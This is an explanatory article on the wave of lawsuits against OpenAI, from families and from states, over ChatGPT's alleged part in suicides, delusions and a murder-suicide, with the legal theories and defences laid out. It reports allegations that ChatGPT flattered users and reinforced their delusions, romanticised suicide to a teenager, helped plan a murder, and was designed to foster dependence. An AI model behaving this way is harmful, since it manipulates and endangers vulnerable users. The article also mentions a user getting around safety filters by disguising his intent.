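Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. Seven more suits followed on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter, is one of the three survivors. The claims include assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter, which are crimes, but a civil suit can't lead to a conviction.

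In December the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions for weeks. Soelberg's own estate filed a separate case in federal court. OpenAI asked for that case to be dismissed because of the similar one in state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this argument on 13 April 2026. He ruled on whether the lawsuits were duplicates and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

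On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped 12 of the California cases as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" (JCCP No. 5431) so that one court could deal with the questions they share. Each plaintiff still has to prove their own case. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raines and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it. The order doesn't give their reasons, but it immediately set them back by pausing every case until a new judge took over. During the pause, nobody could file a motion to force the other side to disclose evidence.

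Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. On 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). The court doesn't appear to have set a trial date, and Swift expected the litigation to last for years.

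There are more than 33 private suits in total, because some are in other courts. They include the Soelberg case and a suit on behalf of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a November 2026 case in which ChatGPT allegedly convinced a North Carolina woman that her husband was abusive and then helped her plan to murder him.

### What the plaintiffs have to prove

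Most of the suits combine several legal theories. The table gives them in simplified form, since the details vary from state to state.

| Theory | What the plaintiff has to prove | Internal evidence that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT is a product, its design was unreasonably dangerous, and the design contributed substantially to the harm | Tests comparing GPT-4o with a less sycophantic version that OpenAI could have released |
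| Failure to warn | OpenAI knew or could have known of a danger that users wouldn't recognise, and a warning would have made a difference | Dated reports of users in crisis, and any warning that staff drafted |
| Negligence | OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would, and this contributed substantially to the harm | Messages in which staff asked for more testing or a delay, and the replies |
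| Deceptive practices | OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead ordinary customers | What safety staff knew when the company made each reassuring statement |

The Raines bring the first two as "strict liability" claims, so they don't have to show that OpenAI was careless. California courts use two tests for a defective design. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the other, the plaintiff shows that the design contributed to the harm, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

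A safer alternative is strong evidence under the second test. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it already had a possible alternative in the older GPT-4 Turbo, which showed less delusional behaviour in the DelusionEval comparison. OpenAI could answer that GPT-4o was better at most other things.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises a difficulty with design claims. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model produces certain words rather than others. Brooks therefore can't identify a line of code that made ChatGPT tell him he was sane, but he can point to decisions people made, such as training the model on users' choices between two replies.

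A failure-to-warn claim depends heavily on when OpenAI knew of the danger. The puzzling emails Altman received in March 2025 came before Brooks's spiral began in May, so they could help show that OpenAI knew of a danger to people like him. They are less useful to the Raines because, as far as is known, they didn't mention suicide.

The plaintiffs also have to show that somebody would have acted on a warning. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026, said, "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it," according to The San Francisco Focal.

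All of the private claims about deaths and breakdowns depend on showing that ChatGPT helped cause the harm. Research has not settled whether chatbots cause psychosis, but a civil jury decides only whether ChatGPT more likely than not contributed substantially to what happened to one person. The jury can base its decision on that person's chats and medical history and on the family's testimony.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

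Strict liability generally applies to products, not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its court filings. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still undecided in the San Francisco cases on 1 December 2026.

The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a boy who died by suicide after using chatbots from another company, Character.AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because the mother's claims focused on specific design features. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. This early ruling let most of the case go ahead, but it doesn't bind California courts.

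Californian decisions differ on how to judge whether social media is a product. According to National Law Review, a state judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", while a federal judge looked at each of a platform's functions separately. Under the second approach, ChatGPT's memory or its tendency to end replies with a question might count as a product even if ChatGPT as a whole did not.

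OpenAI could win this argument and still lose at trial, because neither negligence claims nor the states' deception claims require a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

The company has also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from claims over content that other people provide. This looks like a harder argument for a chatbot than for a social network, because ChatGPT itself generated the replies that the families are suing over.

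### The allegations about OpenAI's conduct

The Raines make their most serious claims about OpenAI's staff "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for claims that plaintiffs believe but don't know first-hand. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they sue up to ten unnamed employees for cutting safety tests short and overriding advice to delay GPT-4o. They promise to add the names once they learn them.

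**Shortened testing.** The Raines allege that Altman sped up GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and deliberately bypassed safety procedures. The evidence outside the lawsuits is mixed. The Financial Times report on cuts to safety testing was about the company in general. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o says outside testers worked from March to June 2024, so some testing began well before the launch and some continued after it. OpenAI maintains in its answer to the Raines that the model passed mental health testing.

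Extra weeks of the existing tests in 2024 could easily have missed the problem, since OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy even in April 2025. The lack of such a test, which OpenAI has publicly admitted, is better evidence of negligence than a short schedule would be.

**Ignored warnings.** OpenAI has admitted that it released HH, the April 2025 update, despite its testers' doubts. HH can't have contributed to Adam Raine's death on 11 April, because its release began 13 days later, and OpenAI had withdrawn it before Brooks asked his first question about pi. But the episode may help the plaintiffs argue that the company habitually discounted testers' doubts. The evidence of warnings about the original GPT-4o comes from unnamed people who told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues had objected to relying so heavily on users' preferences.

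**Design for engagement.** In their request to group the cases, the November plaintiffs allege that these features were meant to create dependence: memory, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, constant invitations to continue and round-the-clock availability. Much of the factual basis is solid. OpenAI has confirmed in its posts that it used user feedback in training, and Turley confirmed on the record that the company tracked return visits. The account of a 5% growth target comes from anonymous employees.

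There is much less evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted users to become dependent, and specialists in the field have denied that trainers think this way. But the plaintiffs may not need to prove intent, because a design can be defective even if the engineers meant well.

**Weaker rules on suicide.** The Raines allege that OpenAI twice loosened its rules to keep people talking. They say that on 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, it replaced an instruction to refuse outright to discuss self-harm with one to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. They also allege that on 12 February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited content and told the model to "take extra care" with them. They say their son Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April.

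The wording is easy to check because OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, but the motive is harder to check. A company might tell a chatbot to keep talking because walking away from a suicidal person is dangerous. OpenAI also says it had been training its models to offer support since early 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a flat refusal until May 2024. Changing the Model Spec also doesn't automatically change what ChatGPT does, as HH's flattery showed.

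The new rule, Adam's worsening state, or both may have caused his heavier use. OpenAI could check whether other users who discussed suicide also began to write much more after 12 February. If they did, that would considerably strengthen the Raines' explanation.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the Raines in court on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death "a tragedy" and argued that his full chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The same day, OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted selected parts of his chats without enough context.

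One of OpenAI's arguments is that Adam broke the terms of use. Its lawyers contend that he deliberately got around the safety filters by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Misuse usually defeats a product claim only if the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will find that difficult to argue. Its safety tests before a launch concentrated on people who try to trick the model, so it knew that users did this. The misuse defense also doesn't work against Suzanne Adams's estate, because she wasn't the person using the chatbot.

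OpenAI's second argument is that Adam was already unwell before he used ChatGPT. He told the chatbot that he had shown several major risk factors for years, including recurring suicidal thoughts. This weakens any claim that ChatGPT made a healthy boy suicidal, but it doesn't rebut the claim that ChatGPT made an ill boy worse, which the November plaintiffs also make. Courts generally hold a defendant responsible for harming a vulnerable person, even if a less vulnerable person would have been unharmed.

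The company also stresses that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. The Times's reporting supports the general point but also describes harmful replies he received. A jury will probably care more about the worst replies than about the number of good ones.

Finally, OpenAI blames Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and other people's failure to respond to "his obvious signs of distress", as quoted in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company points out that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. California allows juries to divide responsibility, so a finding that others were 30% to blame would normally reduce the damages without ending the case. The argument could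 also hurt OpenAI, because if the signs were obvious to the people around Adam, a jury may ask why they weren't obvious in his chats, where OpenAI's software had allegedly flagged more than 200 messages.

Outside court, OpenAI emphasises its later safety changes. In February 2026 it pointed to parental controls, better detection of distress and the upcoming Trusted Contact feature, and asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerged. California law normally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. But the state's courts have allowed such evidence in strict liability cases, where the families could use it to show that a safer design was possible.

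The Habib case will test how far the improvements help OpenAI. Mathias died after the company had retired GPT-4o, introduced parental controls and updated ChatGPT to recognise distress, but four months before it launched ChatGPT for Teens. His father alleges that when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, the chatbot didn't end the conversation or alert anyone, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. If the chats confirm this, OpenAI can't blame the failure on an old model.

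### The states and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable harm to the community as a whole. It also seeks to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features went into ChatGPT. Much of the case concerns advertising. The state quotes OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and useful for managing health care, and objects that the advertisements didn't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The state also alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT, but cites no source for the figure.

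Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. They filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. As evidence, they cite the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that OpenAI claimed for its app, and a broken promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some of the claims, such as those about bad tax advice and AI agents that break into computers, have little to do with users in crisis.

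To prove deception, the states have to show that OpenAI did not deliver what it promised, but unlike the families, they don't need to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. One possible example of deception is the three-hour wait before alerts to parents work, which OpenAI's help pages did not mention at first.

Timing is a problem for the states. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of their allegations may date from before August 2026, when ChatGPT for Teens came out. A company can be liable for past conduct, but a court has less reason to order changes that the company has already made. The states reply that it is far from clear the current version is safer. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

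The obvious model for these suits is the case against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. If OpenAI also settles, the states may get safer products sooner, but the public may never see the evidence a trial would produce.

A group of states has also sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, began its own inquiry in summer 2026. In October of that year, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry isn't a finding that either company broke the law.

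### What the courts have brought to light

Most of the evidence to emerge so far consists of users' conversations. OpenAI gave the court Adam Raine's transcripts under seal, which protected his privacy but prevented outsiders from checking either side's quotations. By 17 December 2025 the family had decided to keep only part of the transcripts secret.

In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of a former boyfriend who she said was stalking her, and kept his account blocked (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, but Edelson, who also represents her, said the company had refused to act for months. Only OpenAI's internal records, not the chat logs, can show when its staff found out.

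It is unclear whether the San Francisco cases have made public any internal record of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. The most revealing private writing in Florida's complaint comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a business. In May 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to read his diary aloud to the jury in that case. Florida quotes an entry about switching to a for-profit company: "Making the money for us sounds great and all." The state dates OpenAI's plans for profit to 2017, so the diary may help establish a motive, but it can't be evidence of what anyone knew about suicidal users eight years later.
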